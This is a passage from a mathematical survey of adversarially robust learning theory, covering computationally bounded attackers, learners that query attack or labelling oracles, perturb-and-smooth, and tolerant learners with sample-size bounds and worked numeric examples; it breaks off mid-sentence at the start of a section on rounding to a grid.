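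Their construction starts with any classifier that errs on a small fraction α of ordinary inputs but on a much larger fraction β of attacked ones. It attaches a digital signature to each input, along with the key to verify it. Anyone can verify a signature, but producing a valid one for a new message requires a secret key or an infeasible amount of computation. The new classifier rejects inputs with invalid signatures and labels the rest as the original classifier would.

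An attacker who changes the input must therefore forge a signature, which a polynomial-time attacker cannot do if the signature scheme is secure. The attacker could instead substitute a verification key for which it knows the secret key. To prevent this, the construction encodes the verification key with an error-correcting code, so replacing the key would require changing a constant fraction of the encoded bits, which is more than the attacker can change. The loss against polynomial-time attackers is then at most α plus a negligible amount.

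An attacker with unlimited time can forge the signature by exhaustive search. Signatures are short, so the forgery changes few extra bits, and it raises the guaranteed loss from about α (say, 1%) to at least β (say, 90%).

Even while the signatures remain secure, the guarantee is weaker than low adversarial loss. An attacker can make the classifier reject an input by flipping one bit, and rejection counts as a success for the defender here but not under the adversarial loss. For classifiers that must always output a label, Garg and colleagues build a separate example with a loss near 0 against polynomial-time attackers and about 1/2 against computationally unlimited ones.

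They also prove that if the data distribution is easy to sample from and polynomial-time attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones, then some problems in NP are hard on average. NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and anyone can check a proposed attack by running the classifier on it.

The construction depends on data that arrive with signatures, and the paper leaves open whether practical tasks such as image classification offer similar protection. For some data, limiting the attacker's time does not help. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed in 2019 that if the features are independent and the budget limits only how many of them the attacker changes, a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples by changing a vanishing fraction of the features.

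Later papers study other effects of limited computation. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022) argues that a model may need fewer parameters to withstand polynomial-time attackers than to withstand unlimited ones. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) limits the defenders' computation instead and examines whether a single attack can work against a whole class of them. Inputs can be arbitrary, and the defender can flag suspicious ones. The paper also cites a result on language models in which no efficient filter can distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones, so limits on computation can favour the attacker too.

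### Attackers who cannot learn the task

Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the guarantees based on query budgets and computing time cover only synthetic distributions. They propose limiting the attacker's ability to learn, and they drop the restriction to small perturbations. Their strong attacker can produce examples of any classifier's mistakes, distributed exactly as those mistakes occur in the data.

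In each round, the learner shows the attacker a classifier and learns from the one mistake the attacker finds. The attacker may draw one fresh labelled example per round. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of rounds is on the order of d times a power of log(1/ε), whereas ordinary learning needs on the order of d/ε examples. With probability at least 2/3, either the learner ends up with error at most ε, or the attacker was not strong against at least one of the classifiers it saw.

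If the task is too hard for anyone to learn to error ε from so few examples, the attacker cannot have been strong. The attacker's examples then differ systematically from the classifier's natural mistakes, and a defender might be able to detect the difference. The theorem does not supply a detector, show that the difference is large enough to detect, or identify which of the classifiers the attacker failed against.

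This protection fails against an attacker who can train an accurate classifier of its own. Almost all of the defender's mistakes are on inputs where its classifier disagrees with the attacker's, so the attacker only has to find one of these inputs that resembles the original.

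## Learners that may query an attacker or a labeller

The learners described so far know the perturbation type U. This is realistic if U(x) is a ball of a chosen radius. But a user may want an image classifier that withstands any change a person wouldn't notice, and nobody can write down the set of images such changes produce. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) study learners that do not know U but can query an attacker during training.

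### A perfect attack oracle

The learner submits a classifier f and a labelled example (x, y) to a perfect attack oracle. The oracle either confirms that f gives the label y to every point in U(x) or returns a point z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y. The oracle can access the whole classifier, whereas the query-limited attackers of 2020 could only read labels one point at a time.

The simplest method, CycleRobust, relies on an online learner, an algorithm that receives examples one at a time and revises its classifier after each mistake:

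1. Go through the training examples in order, asking the oracle to attack the current classifier on each.
2. Whenever the oracle returns a point z, pass (z, y) to the online learner as a mistake and continue with the revised classifier.
3. Stop after a complete pass without a successful attack.

Suppose H contains the thresholds at the whole numbers from 1 to 16. The sample is again 1 and 3 with label 0, and 6 and 9 with label 1. The attacker can shift inputs by up to 1, but the learner does not know this. The online learner picks the middle remaining threshold, rounding down, so it starts at 8. The oracle attacks the example at 6 by returning 5, which leaves the thresholds from 1 to 5, and the learner moves to 3. On the second pass, the oracle attacks the example at 3 by returning 4, which leaves only the threshold at 5. The oracle finds no attack on the third pass. The learner has made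 12 calls to the oracle and still does not know the attacker's radius.

In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in H correctly labels every point the oracle can return, so the number of successful attacks cannot exceed the online learner's mistake bound. The best possible mistake bound is the Littlestone dimension ℓ of the class. This is the largest number of points an opponent can present one at a time, declaring each prediction wrong, while some hypothesis still fits all the declared labels. For the 16 thresholds, ℓ is 4, because each mistake can leave half of the remaining thresholds possible. For thresholds at arbitrary real numbers, ℓ is infinite, although their VC dimension is 1.

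At most ℓ training examples lead to successful attacks, and these examples determine the final classifier. A compression argument shows that on the order of (ℓ + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. Every pass except the last contains a successful attack, so the number of oracle calls is at most about ℓ times the number of examples.

Because ℓ can be far larger than the VC dimension d, Montasser and colleagues also use CycleRobust in place of RERM inside the 2019 learner. The sample size is then on the order of d·d\*²/ε, up to logarithmic factors, but the number of oracle calls is ℓ times a factor exponential in d²·d\*². In 2026, Montasser used bagging to reduce this exponential factor to a polynomial in d and d\*.

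Some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable. Suppose the input 0 has label 0 and the input 1 has label 1. The attacker can move input 0 to any point below a hidden number s, and input 1 to any point at or above s. Only the threshold at s labels all these points correctly, and each wrong guess may reveal only whether s is higher or lower. If s has n possible positions, the learner needs on the order of log n calls, even if it knows the data distribution. If s can be any real number, the learner may never find it. Montasser and colleagues prove a lower bound on the order of log log ℓ for every class, so no class with infinite ℓ is learnable in this way.

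In the agnostic setting, one of their algorithms makes a number of oracle calls quadratic in the sample size, but it only guarantees a loss of at most 2·opt(U) + ε. If the best hypothesis has an adversarial loss of 10%, the algorithm's output may have a loss of slightly more than 20%. Another algorithm achieves opt(U) + ε, but its bound on oracle calls is exponential in the sample size.

### When the attacker misses

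These guarantees require the user to supply a program that finds an attack whenever one exists. Programs for several perturbation types are easy to combine, because the learner can call each in turn. But guaranteeing that a search will find any existing attack is generally intractable, even for simple perturbation types. Practical methods such as projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an input to increase the model's loss, can miss attacks that exist. CycleRobust may then stop with a vulnerable classifier, and the bound on L(h; U) no longer holds.

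Montasser and colleagues can still guarantee a low rate of successful attacks by an imperfect attacker, provided the learner trains against that attacker. Their learner attacks its current classifier on fresh examples, revises it after each success, and outputs the first classifier to withstand enough attacks in a row. If the learner makes at most ℓ = 10 revisions, it considers at most 11 classifiers. A classifier that fails more than 5% of the time withstands 141 attacks in a row with probability below 1/1,100, so with 99% confidence the learner outputs no such classifier. It needs at most 11 × 141 = 1,551 examples.

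This guarantee does not cover a stronger attacker or one that changes its method after training. A learner that keeps updating after deployment can handle these attackers, with at most ℓ successful attacks in total, but it must see every attacked input and its true label. Both results assume that some hypothesis in H withstands the attacker completely.

### Perturbation types in a known order

A user who cannot specify U exactly may still know, for example, that it is a ball of some radius. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume that U belongs to a known family of perturbation types. One type counts as smaller than another if its margin area lies inside the other's for every hypothesis in H. Balls of different radii are always ordered in this sense.

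If the family is ordered and the data are realizable under the true type, the learner needs no oracle. It picks a hypothesis that withstands the largest type possible on the sample. In the sample above, the threshold at 4.5 withstands every shift smaller than 1.5, and no threshold withstands a larger shift. The true radius must be below 1.5, so the learner does not need to know it.

The 2023 paper's sample bound is on the order of d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε, because its proof uses compression. That bound now looks much too high. The realizable proof by Hanneke and Shaeiri requires only that each voter belongs to H and is correct on every perturbation of the examples in its own subset. Hypotheses chosen for the largest possible type meet both requirements, so binomial bagging should again need only on the order of d/ε examples.

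Uncertainty about the radius was also the main argument for tolerance. For realizable data, an ordered family handles this uncertainty without weakening the benchmark or requiring the learner to know any radius. A tolerant learner still has to know both U and V.

Agnostic data are harder to learn from. Suppose there are three points, A, B and C. The data are A with label 1 a quarter of the time and C with label 0 otherwise. B never occurs in the data, but the attacker can move A to B, and perhaps C as well. The two hypotheses in H both label A and C correctly and differ only on B.

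| Hypothesis | Loss if only A can move to B | Loss if A and C can both move to B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels B as 1 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Labels B as 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The two perturbation types are ordered, but they produce identical samples, so no learner can tell from the samples which hypothesis to choose. One call to a perfect attack oracle is enough to decide. The learner submits the first hypothesis with the example C, and the oracle returns B only if the adversary can move C to B.

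Lechner and colleagues extend this idea to any ordered family and any class of finite VC dimension. The learner lists the subsets of its sample that some hypothesis can fit robustly, finds the largest type each subset allows, and sorts the subsets by this type. To test a subset, it calls the oracle to attack the corresponding hypothesis on every example in the subset. If an attack succeeds, the true type is larger than the subset allows. A sample of m examples has at most 2^m subsets, so a binary search takes about m tests of at most m calls each. The learner then compresses the largest subset compatible with the true type.

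The number of oracle calls does not depend on ℓ, so thresholds on the real line become learnable. But the method is not practical as it stands. With 1,000 examples, it makes at most about a million calls but may have to list 2^1,000 subsets.

The user must supply a family that contains the true type and a subroutine that finds the largest type a sample allows. If the radius is a k-bit number, the subroutine can find it with about k calls to RERM. The paper leaves open whether an approximate subroutine would be enough. For agnostic data, the user also needs the attack oracle, and if an attack is missed, the binary search can return a type that is too small.

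If a family is not ordered, the learner needs the oracle even for realizable data. Suppose the inputs are −3 with label 1 and 3 with label 0, and H contains the classifiers that give label 1 up to some cut-off. If the left input can move by anything less than 4 and the right by anything less than 2, the cut-off must be at 1, and if the two distances are swapped, it must be at −1. The sample is the same in both cases, so the learner cannot choose the cut-off from the sample alone. With an oracle, it can train one hypothesis for each ordered part of the family and use the oracle to choose among them. For example, balls in four different norms form four ordered parts. But if the two distances can be any numbers that add up to 6, the cut-off can be anywhere between the inputs, and no finite number of calls is enough.

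### Asking for labels near the training examples

Under the exact notion of robustness, which compares h(z) with the true label of z, random examples alone are not enough to learn robustly if the distribution is arbitrary. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) proves this for every non-trivial class. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) examines which queries make robust learning possible in this setting.

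A local membership query returns the true label of one point within distance λ of a training input. The user must supply a labeller, who is often a person. Queries are limited to nearby points because, in a 1992 experiment with handwritten characters, human labellers often found the algorithm's queries meaningless.

Even a perfect labeller gives little help with conjunctions, which are rules such as "bit 1 is 1 and bit 4 is 0". Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bit strings and the attacker can flip ρ bits. Gourdeau and colleagues take two separate groups of 2ρ bits, pick at random one conjunction that fixes every bit of the first group and one that fixes every bit of the second, and make one of the two the true rule. Each group has 2^(2ρ) such conjunctions, and a label of 0 rules out at most one in each group. After 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries, there is still at least a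 1/4 chance that every label has been 0 and the learner cannot tell which of the two rules is true.

The choice matters because a random string meets at least half of a conjunction's 2ρ conditions with probability at least 1/2. The attacker can then make the conjunction true by flipping the bits that fail the other conditions, and the other conjunction usually stays false. The learner's expected loss is therefore at least 15/256, or about 6%. For strings of 80 bits and an attacker who can flip 20, about a million examples and half a million queries are not enough to avoid this loss. The query radius λ makes no difference, because each query tests only one point. Labelling errors can only make the learner's task harder.

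### Equivalence queries and the attacker's radius

In a local equivalence query, the learner submits a hypothesis h and a training input x, and the oracle either confirms that h matches the true rule everywhere within distance λ of x or returns a point where they differ. For the exact notion, this oracle plays the role of the perfect attack oracle.

If λ is smaller than the attacker's radius ρ, no learner can robustly learn conjunctions, or many other classes, under every distribution. Suppose λ = 2, ρ = 3 and the only input that occurs is a string of zeros. The true rule is either "the first three bits are 1" or "the first four bits are 1". Both rules assign 0 to every string within two flips of the input, so no query can distinguish them. But they disagree on the string in which only the first three bits are 1, which the attacker can reach. If each rule is equally likely, the learner's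 expected loss is at least 1/2, however many examples and queries it has.

If λ = ρ, the learner can use the same loop as CycleRobust, and it makes at most about ℓ times as many queries as there are examples. Conjunctions need fewer queries. The learner starts with a conjunction that requires every bit to be both 0 and 1, so it is never true. Whenever the learner sees an input that the true rule labels 1, it removes the conditions that the input violates. Its hypothesis always keeps all the conditions of the true rule, so the oracle can return only points that the true rule labels 1 and the hypothesis labels 0, and the learner removes at least one condition for each of them.

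For n bits and m examples, the learner makes at most m + 2n queries. With 80 bits, 1,850 examples and 2,010 queries are enough to keep the loss to at most 5% with 99% confidence. These numbers hold for every distribution and do not grow with ρ.

The user must supply a way to compare a classifier with the truth throughout a neighbourhood, which takes much more than labelling single points. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest approximating the oracle with a simulated attacker that searches for the classifier's errors, and regard this as a form of adversarial training. If the search misses errors, the learner may stop too early. If the search covers a smaller radius than the real attacker's, the impossibility result applies, and more data does not solve the problem.

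### Attackers with limited precision

For half-spaces with real-valued inputs, even a perfect equivalence oracle may return counterexamples forever. Suppose the inputs are −1 and 1, the true threshold is 0 and the attacker can move inputs by up to 1.5. Whenever the learner's threshold is slightly off, the oracle can return a point between that threshold and 0. The 2022 paper originally claimed a bound on the number of queries for half-spaces whenever the original inputs are some distance from the boundary. This claim was later corrected because the attacker may still reach points arbitrarily close to the boundary, as in this example.

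Gourdeau and colleagues therefore limit the attacker's precision to some τ > 0. The attacker may use a point z only if the ball of radius τ around z lies within its reach, the hypothesis and the true rule are each constant on that ball, and they disagree there. In the example, where the attacker can reach an interval of length 5, a suitable online learner makes at most 7 mistakes when τ = 0.01.

For half-spaces in n dimensions, the learner can use the Perceptron, an online algorithm that adjusts its weights after each mistake. If every point the attacker can reach lies within distance B of the origin, on the order of (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, with at most B²/τ² queries per example. For B = 2.5 and τ = 0.01, that is up to 62,500 queries per example.

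The user must supply B, a realistic value of τ and an equivalence oracle with the attacker's full radius. An oracle that misses errors can again leave the classifier vulnerable, and even a perfect oracle does not protect against an attacker more precise than τ. In the example, the oracle accepts a learned threshold of 0.01, because the region between 0 and 0.01 is too narrow to contain a ball of radius 0.01. An attacker without the precision limit can move both inputs to 0.005, where the learned threshold gives the wrong label, so the loss is 1. For parity functions on bit strings, the precision limit rules out every attack if τ is at least 1, because no ball of that radius has a constant label.

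## Perturbing the training data and smoothing the predictions

A learner that relies on an attack oracle needs a program that never misses an attack, and RERM must be able to do nearly the same on the training sample. In 2023 Ashtiani and colleagues showed that a learner needs neither the oracle nor RERM if the user accepts tolerance. Their method, perturb-and-smooth, randomly perturbs the training inputs, runs an ordinary learner once and averages the classifier's predictions over a small neighbourhood. Perturbation and smoothing were both already common in practice. Larry Yaeger and colleagues trained a handwriting recognizer on randomly altered samples in 1996, and smoothing later became a popular way to certify individual predictions. As far as Ashtiani and colleagues knew, nobody had proved a PAC guarantee for either technique.

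### The algorithm

As before, U(x), V(x) and W(x) are the balls of radius r, (1 + γ)r and γr around x. The learner takes three steps:

1. Move each training input x to a point drawn uniformly at random from V(x), and keep the label.
2. Train any ordinary PAC learner for H, such as ERM, on the moved points. Call the resulting classifier g.
3. Label each new input z with the majority label that g gives in W(z). A tie counts as 1.

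The output, called a smoothed classifier, may lie outside H.

Smoothing helps with the class on which every proper learner fails. The hypotheses in this class label everything 1 except for isolated points. A randomly moved training point almost surely never lands on one of these exceptions, so ERM may well return a hypothesis that is vulnerable at many centres. But the exceptions take up no volume in W(z), so the majority label is 1 everywhere and the smoothed classifier has zero adversarial loss. If the exceptions were small regions instead of points, smoothing would still remove any that filled less than half of every ball of radius γr.

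### From low average error to robustness

The proof assumes the data are tolerantly realizable, meaning opt(V) = 0. For each example (x, y), let q(x) be the fraction of V(x) on which g gives a label other than y.

Drawing an example and then moving its input at random defines a new distribution, and the moved training points are an independent sample from it. A hypothesis with zero adversarial loss under V gives the label y throughout V(x), so it has zero error on the new distribution. The moved data are therefore realizable in the ordinary sense. With enough examples, g has error at most ε₀ on the new distribution with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε₀ the learner chooses. This error is the average of q(x) over the original distribution.

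An attacker can fool the smoothed classifier at a point z in U(x) only if g is wrong on at least half of W(z). W(z) lies inside V(x), and volume in n-dimensional Euclidean space grows as the n-th power of the radius, so W(z) fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^n of V(x). Let λ be one third of that fraction. If q(x) ≤ λ, then g is wrong on at most a third of W(z), even if all its errors in V(x) fall inside W(z). This holds for every z in U(x), so the smoothed classifier gives the correct label at every point the attacker can reach.

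It remains to bound how often q(x) exceeds λ. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average at most ε₀ exceeds λ with probability at most ε₀/λ. The smoothed classifier's expected adversarial loss under U is therefore at most ε₀/λ, and the learner can make this equal to ε by choosing ε₀ = λε. Since ordinary learning to error ε₀ takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε₀ examples, where d is the VC dimension, the number of examples that suffices is on the order of

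((d + log(1/δ))/ε) · (1 + 1/γ)^n.

In the plane with γ = 0.1, λ is 1/363. To guarantee an adversarial loss of at most 5%, g must have an error of at most about 0.014% on the moved points.

### Doubling dimension

The proof uses geometry only to compare the sizes of two balls, so it also works outside Euclidean space. Ashtiani and colleagues wanted a general result because an attacker might rotate an image, shift it or add light fog, and a suitably chosen distance can describe such changes.

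They measure the complexity of a space by its doubling dimension, which is log₂ M, where M is the smallest number such that M balls of half the radius can cover any ball. On a line, two intervals of half the length cover any interval, so the doubling dimension is 1. Covering a disc in the plane takes seven discs of half the radius, so the plane's doubling dimension is log₂ 7, or about 2.8. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) notes that n-dimensional Euclidean space has a doubling dimension proportional to n, but that a space can have a low doubling dimension without having a low Euclidean dimension.

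Such a space also needs a substitute for volume. Every complete space of doubling dimension k has a measure under which doubling a ball's radius multiplies its size by at most a constant C, where C is at most 2^O(k). Suppose r = 1 and γ = 0.1, so that W(z) has radius 0.1. Doubling this radius five times gives a ball of radius 3.2 around z. Every point of V(x) is within 2.1 of z, so the ball contains V(x), and V(x) is at most C⁵ times as large as W(z). In the plane C is 4, so this argument bounds the ratio by 1,024, although the true ratio is 121. The general bound is looser in the same way, with a factor of (1 + 1/γ)^O(k), where the constant in the exponent is unspecified. The sample complexity is then on the order of d/ε times this factor, leaving out the term for δ.

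A curve in a space of 1,000 dimensions can have a doubling dimension close to 1. This low dimension helps only if the attacker must stay on the curve and the learner can also sample its random perturbations from the curve. The relevant dimension is the number of pixels if the attacker can change every pixel of an image independently.

### Why the method fails in high dimension

The Euclidean factor (1 + 1/γ)^n grows exponentially with the dimension n. The last column of the table is for images of 28 by 28 pixels.

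| Tolerance γ | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 784 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1,024 | about 10^236 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 | 59,049 | about 10^374 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 121 | 26 billion | about 10^816 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 10,201 | about 10^20 | about 10^1571 |

Ignoring constants and the term for δ, with d = 10, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, perturb-and-smooth takes about 12,100 examples in the plane and 2.6 trillion in ten dimensions. Under the same assumptions, the 2019 learner takes up to 204,700 examples and Montasser's bagging takes 100. In 2023, perturb-and-smooth was therefore an improvement for complex classes in low dimension, but not in high dimension.

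This method can need exponentially many examples, so the exponential factor is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose all the data is a single input x with label 1, and H contains only two hypotheses. One labels everything 1, and the other labels the ball of radius γr around some point z in U(x) as 0 and everything else as 1. ERM can rule out the second hypothesis only if a moved training point lands in that ball, which has probability (γ/(1 + γ))^n for each example. Until then, ERM may return the second hypothesis, and smoothing does not fix the error because g labels all of W(z) as 0. With γ = 0.1 in ten dimensions, ruling out the second hypothesis with 99% confidence takes about 120 billion examples, while RERM under V needs one.

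The learner could reuse its data by moving each training input many times instead of once. In this example, a single training input would then be enough, but the learner would still have to draw 120 billion random points around it.

Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, proved that a number of draws of this kind is unavoidable when the learner does not know the perturbation sets and can explore them only by drawing random points. Their construction has two inputs with opposite labels and two linear classifiers, one with its boundary midway between the inputs and one that gives both inputs the same label. The perturbation sets are either two separate balls or the same balls with small bumps that reach across the midpoint and overlap. The midway classifier has zero loss without the bumps but a loss of 1 with them, which makes the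 other classifier, with a loss of 1/2, the better choice. The learner cannot tell which case it faces until a random point lands in a bump. For perturbation sets of diameter D and a reference type that extends a distance s beyond them, this takes on the order of (D/s)^n draws.

That lower bound does not apply to balls of known radius, and later tolerant learners for such balls avoid the exponential factor. One learner, published by Ashtiani and colleagues in 2025, has a factor that grows like n·log(1 + 1/γ) instead, but it needs RERM.

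### When every hypothesis makes mistakes

The guarantee covers only tolerantly realizable data. If even the best hypothesis makes some errors on the moved points, the learner cannot make ε₀ as small as the proof requires. In two dimensions with γ = 0.1, the bound ε₀/λ exceeds 1 when g's error on the moved points is above 0.28%.

The method itself can also fail on such data, however many examples it has. Suppose H contains two hypotheses, A and B, and the inputs are widely separated points in the plane. A is wrong throughout V(x) for 1% of the examples and right throughout V(x) for the rest. B is wrong near every input, but only on a disc of radius γr centred at a point the attacker can reach.

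| Hypothesis | Error on moved points | Adversarial loss under V | Adversarial loss under U after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 0.83% | 100% | 100% |

B's disc fills only 1/121 of V(x), so B has the lower average error and ERM returns B once the sample is large enough. Smoothing leaves the centre of each disc mislabelled, and the attacker succeeds on every example, although opt(V) is only 1%. Apart from errors of zero volume, a hypothesis has zero average error exactly when it has zero adversarial loss. Among imperfect hypotheses, however, the one with lower average error can have higher adversarial loss.

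### One training run and many evaluations

In low dimension, training is efficient whenever ordinary learning is, because the learner draws one random point per example and calls an ordinary learner once. The alternatives without tolerance need more calls. Ashtiani and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro for attackers with k options at each input. Those three gave a reduction that calls an ordinary learner on the order of log² k times, and they proved that on the order of log k calls are necessary. With tolerance, one call is enough even though the attacker can choose any of the infinitely many points in a ball.

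Each prediction, however, takes many evaluations of g. There is usually no formula for the majority label in W(z), so the learner estimates it by evaluating g at random points of W(z). The proof therefore sets λ so that g is wrong on at most a third of W(z), although any fraction below half would make the majority label correct. With that margin, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 83 random points give the correct majority with probability at least 99%. To label 10,000 inputs with a total failure probability of at most 1%, the learner needs 249 points for each, and neither number of points depends on the dimension.

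The learner should draw new random points for every prediction. If it reused its random offsets and the attacker knew them, the attacker could search U(x) for a point where those offsets give the wrong majority vote. Even with new draws, an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly will occasionally see a wrong label.

### Two points on a line

Ashtiani and colleagues use thresholds on a line to show that perturb-and-smooth needs tolerance. Suppose the input is −1 with label 0 half of the time and 1 with label 1 the other half. An attacker who can shift the input by any amount less than 1 can move −1 to any point between −2 and 0, and 1 to any point between 0 and 2, so only the threshold at 0 has zero adversarial loss.

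Without tolerance, V is the same as U, so the learner moves each training input by less than 1. With 1,000 examples, the moved points closest to 0 are typically about 0.004 away on either side. ERM can return any threshold between them, and nothing makes an ordinary learner pick exactly 0. If it returns 0.001, its error on the moved points is tiny, but the attacker can move the input 1 to 0.0005, where the classifier gives the label 0. The expected adversarial loss is therefore 1/2. More data brings the threshold closer to 0, but the loss remains 1/2 unless the threshold is exactly 0.

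Smoothing doesn't help because it leaves the threshold unchanged. A symmetric interval around any point to the right of the threshold has more points labelled 1 than 0, and an interval around any point to the left has more labelled 0 than 1.

The problem itself is easy. Once the training sample contains both inputs, RERM must return the threshold at 0, because no other threshold has zero loss on the sample. A sample of eight examples contains both inputs with probability above 99%.

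### What the larger radius costs

Suppose the user keeps the actual radius at 1 and adds a tolerance of γ = 0.1. Under the reference type V, both inputs can now reach the region between −0.1 and 0.1, so every threshold fails on at least one of them. The benchmark opt(V) is 1/2, while opt(U) is still 0. A tolerant learner only has to achieve L(ĥ; U) ≤ 1/2 + ε, and labeling everything 0 meets this requirement without using the data. The theorem for perturb-and-smooth no longer applies, because the data are not tolerantly realizable.

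Choosing a smaller γ does not help. At γ = 0.001 the reference sets still overlap, so opt(V) is still 1/2. Although the radii then differ by only 0.1%, one benchmark requires a robust classifier while the other requires almost nothing.

An increase of 1/2 is the largest possible if H contains both constant classifiers, since one of them is right at least half the time. Without them the increase can be larger, and opt(V) would rise from 0 to 1 if the threshold at 0 were the only hypothesis in H. The increase is smaller when few inputs lie close to the critical distance. If the inputs are spread evenly from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, with the same labels as before, opt(V) equals γ for small γ, so a tolerance of 0.1 raises the benchmark from 0 to 10%.

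The user can also keep the benchmark at 0 and accept a smaller protected radius. Suppose the two inputs are the same as before, the reference radius is 1 and the actual radius is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The tolerance parameter γ is again 0.1, but the data are now tolerantly realizable, and any threshold within 0.09 of 0 is good enough. ERM is certain to return such a threshold once at least one moved point has landed in each of the two strips of width 0.09 on either side of 0. Each example has a 1 in 44 chance of landing in a given strip, so 231 examples are enough for 99% confidence. With γ = 0.01, the protected radius rises to 0.99 and the number of examples to about 2,140.

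## Tolerant learners whose sample size grows only linearly with dimension

The error that perturb-and-smooth can allow on the randomly moved points shrinks exponentially with the dimension n, and the number of examples grows to match. Three other approaches pay only for the logarithm of that requirement. Leaving out further logarithmic factors and the term for δ, they need roughly

d·n·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε examples for tolerantly realizable data and d·n·log(1 + 1/γ)/ε² for agnostic data,

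where d is the VC dimension. With γ = 0.1 in ten dimensions, the factor (1 + 1/γ)^n is about 26 billion, while n·ln(1 + 1/γ) is about 24.

### Boosting before smoothing

The first approach, from the same 2023 paper by Ashtiani and colleagues as perturb-and-smooth, adds a smoothing step to the compression scheme of the 2019 learner. As before, U(x), V(x) and W(x) are balls of radius r, (1 + γ)r and γr, and λ is one third of (γ/(1 + γ))^n. If a classifier is wrong on at most a fraction λ of V(x), smoothing over W gives the correct label at every point of U(x).

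Suppose some hypothesis in H has zero adversarial loss under V on a sample of m examples. The learner then does the following:

1. Inflate the sample. Picking a training example at random and then a random point in its V(x) defines a distribution over labelled points.
2. Boost until the majority vote has error at most λ/m under this distribution.
3. Smooth the vote over W.

Each training example has weight 1/m in the distribution, so even if all the vote's errors lie around a single example, they fill at most a fraction λ of that example's V(x). The smoothed vote therefore has zero adversarial loss under U on the whole sample.

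Boosting reaches this accuracy quickly. If every voter has weighted error of at most 1/3, T rounds leave an error of at most e^(−T/18). The proof uses 18·ln(2m/λ) rounds, which bring the error down to λ/(2m) and leave a margin for approximating the infinite inflated sample by a finite one. With a million examples and γ = 0.1, that is 713 rounds in ten dimensions and 1,145 in twenty. Each extra dimension makes the required error 11 times smaller but adds only about 43 rounds. Boosting needs only more rounds because it reaches this error on a sample the learner already has, whereas perturb-and-smooth needs more examples to reach its tiny error on fresh data.

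The learner can rebuild each voter by running RERM under V on about d of the original examples, as in the 2019 work. The compression size is therefore about d times the number of rounds, and the compression bound then gives the sample size above. In a general metric space, a constant times the doubling dimension replaces n.

The sample size does not depend on the dual VC dimension d\*. The 2019 learner kept about d\* voters so that the vote stayed correct at every perturbation. In the tolerant learner, smoothing corrects the remaining errors, so the learner can stop after a few hundred rounds and keep every voter.

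For agnostic data, the learner first finds the largest subset of the sample that some hypothesis fits with zero loss under V. This step avoids the failure of perturb-and-smooth in the earlier example with hypotheses A and B, because B fits no example under V and the learner keeps the 99% of examples that A fits.

The scheme is not practical as it stands because the finite set that replaces the inflated sample has size proportional to m²/λ². In ten dimensions with γ = 0.1, 1/λ² alone is about 6 × 10^21.

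### One robust classifier, then smoothing

In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues replaced the boosting with a single RERM call. Their algorithm, RERM-and-smooth, has two steps:

1. Run RERM under the reference type V on the training sample. Call the result ĥ.
2. Label each new input z with the majority label that ĥ gives in W(z).

RERM under V can overfit badly, as it does on the class where every proper learner fails. Smoothing removes that class's isolated exceptional points, but we must prove that it also removes every other kind of error RERM might make.

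To do so, the proof places a third perturbation type C between U and V. Each C(x) is a finite subset of V(x) with the following property: whenever a hypothesis in H gives some label on at least a fraction λ of V(x), it also gives that label to at least one point of C(x). VC theory guarantees that such a set, called a λ-net, exists with about d/λ points, up to a logarithm. Every hypothesis h then satisfies

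L(smoothed h; U) ≤ L(h; C) ≤ L(h; V).

The second inequality holds because C(x) lies inside V(x). To prove the first, suppose the attacker moves x to a point z in U(x) that the smoothed classifier mislabels. Then h is wrong on at least half of W(z). Since W(z) fills a fraction 3λ of V(x), h is wrong on at least 1.5λ of V(x), so it is wrong at some point of C(x).

The middle term is useful because a finite perturbation type has a simple loss class. If every perturbation set has at most k points, the loss class has VC dimension at most on the order of d·log k, as Idan Attias and colleagues showed in 2022. The proof counts labellings, as in the earlier argument about perfect attackers. H can produce all 2^m patterns of losses on m inputs only if 2^m ≤ (ekm/d)^d. For d = 10 and γ = 0.1 in ten dimensions, the net has k ≈ 780 billion points, but the inequality fails at m = 465, so the VC dimension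 of the loss class is below 465.

RERM therefore generalizes under C even if it does not under V. The logarithm of k is about log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ), so on realizable data RERM-and-smooth needs on the order of

(d·(log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, up to other logarithmic factors.

The learner never has to construct C. On realizable data, ĥ has zero loss under V on the training sample, so it also has zero loss there under any type contained in V. It is therefore a valid output of RERM under C for any choice of nets in the proof. By uniform convergence, its loss under C is at most ε on fresh data, and the first inequality gives the same bound for the smoothed classifier.

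For agnostic data, Ashtiani and colleagues run RERM under C instead of V, so their learner must know the nets. This change appears to be unnecessary, because RERM under V seems to work too, with the usual 1/ε² in place of 1/ε in the sample size. Let h\* be the best hypothesis under V, and let ĥ again be the output of RERM under V. On the training sample, the loss of ĥ under C is at most its loss under V, which is at most the loss of h\* under V. That last loss is close to opt(V) by Hoeffding's inequality, since h\* does not depend on the sample. Uniform convergence under C then bounds the loss of ĥ on fresh data by opt(V) + ε.

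### Rounding to a grid

The second algorithm in the 2025 paper, RERM-and-discretize, uses a finite type that the learner can construct:

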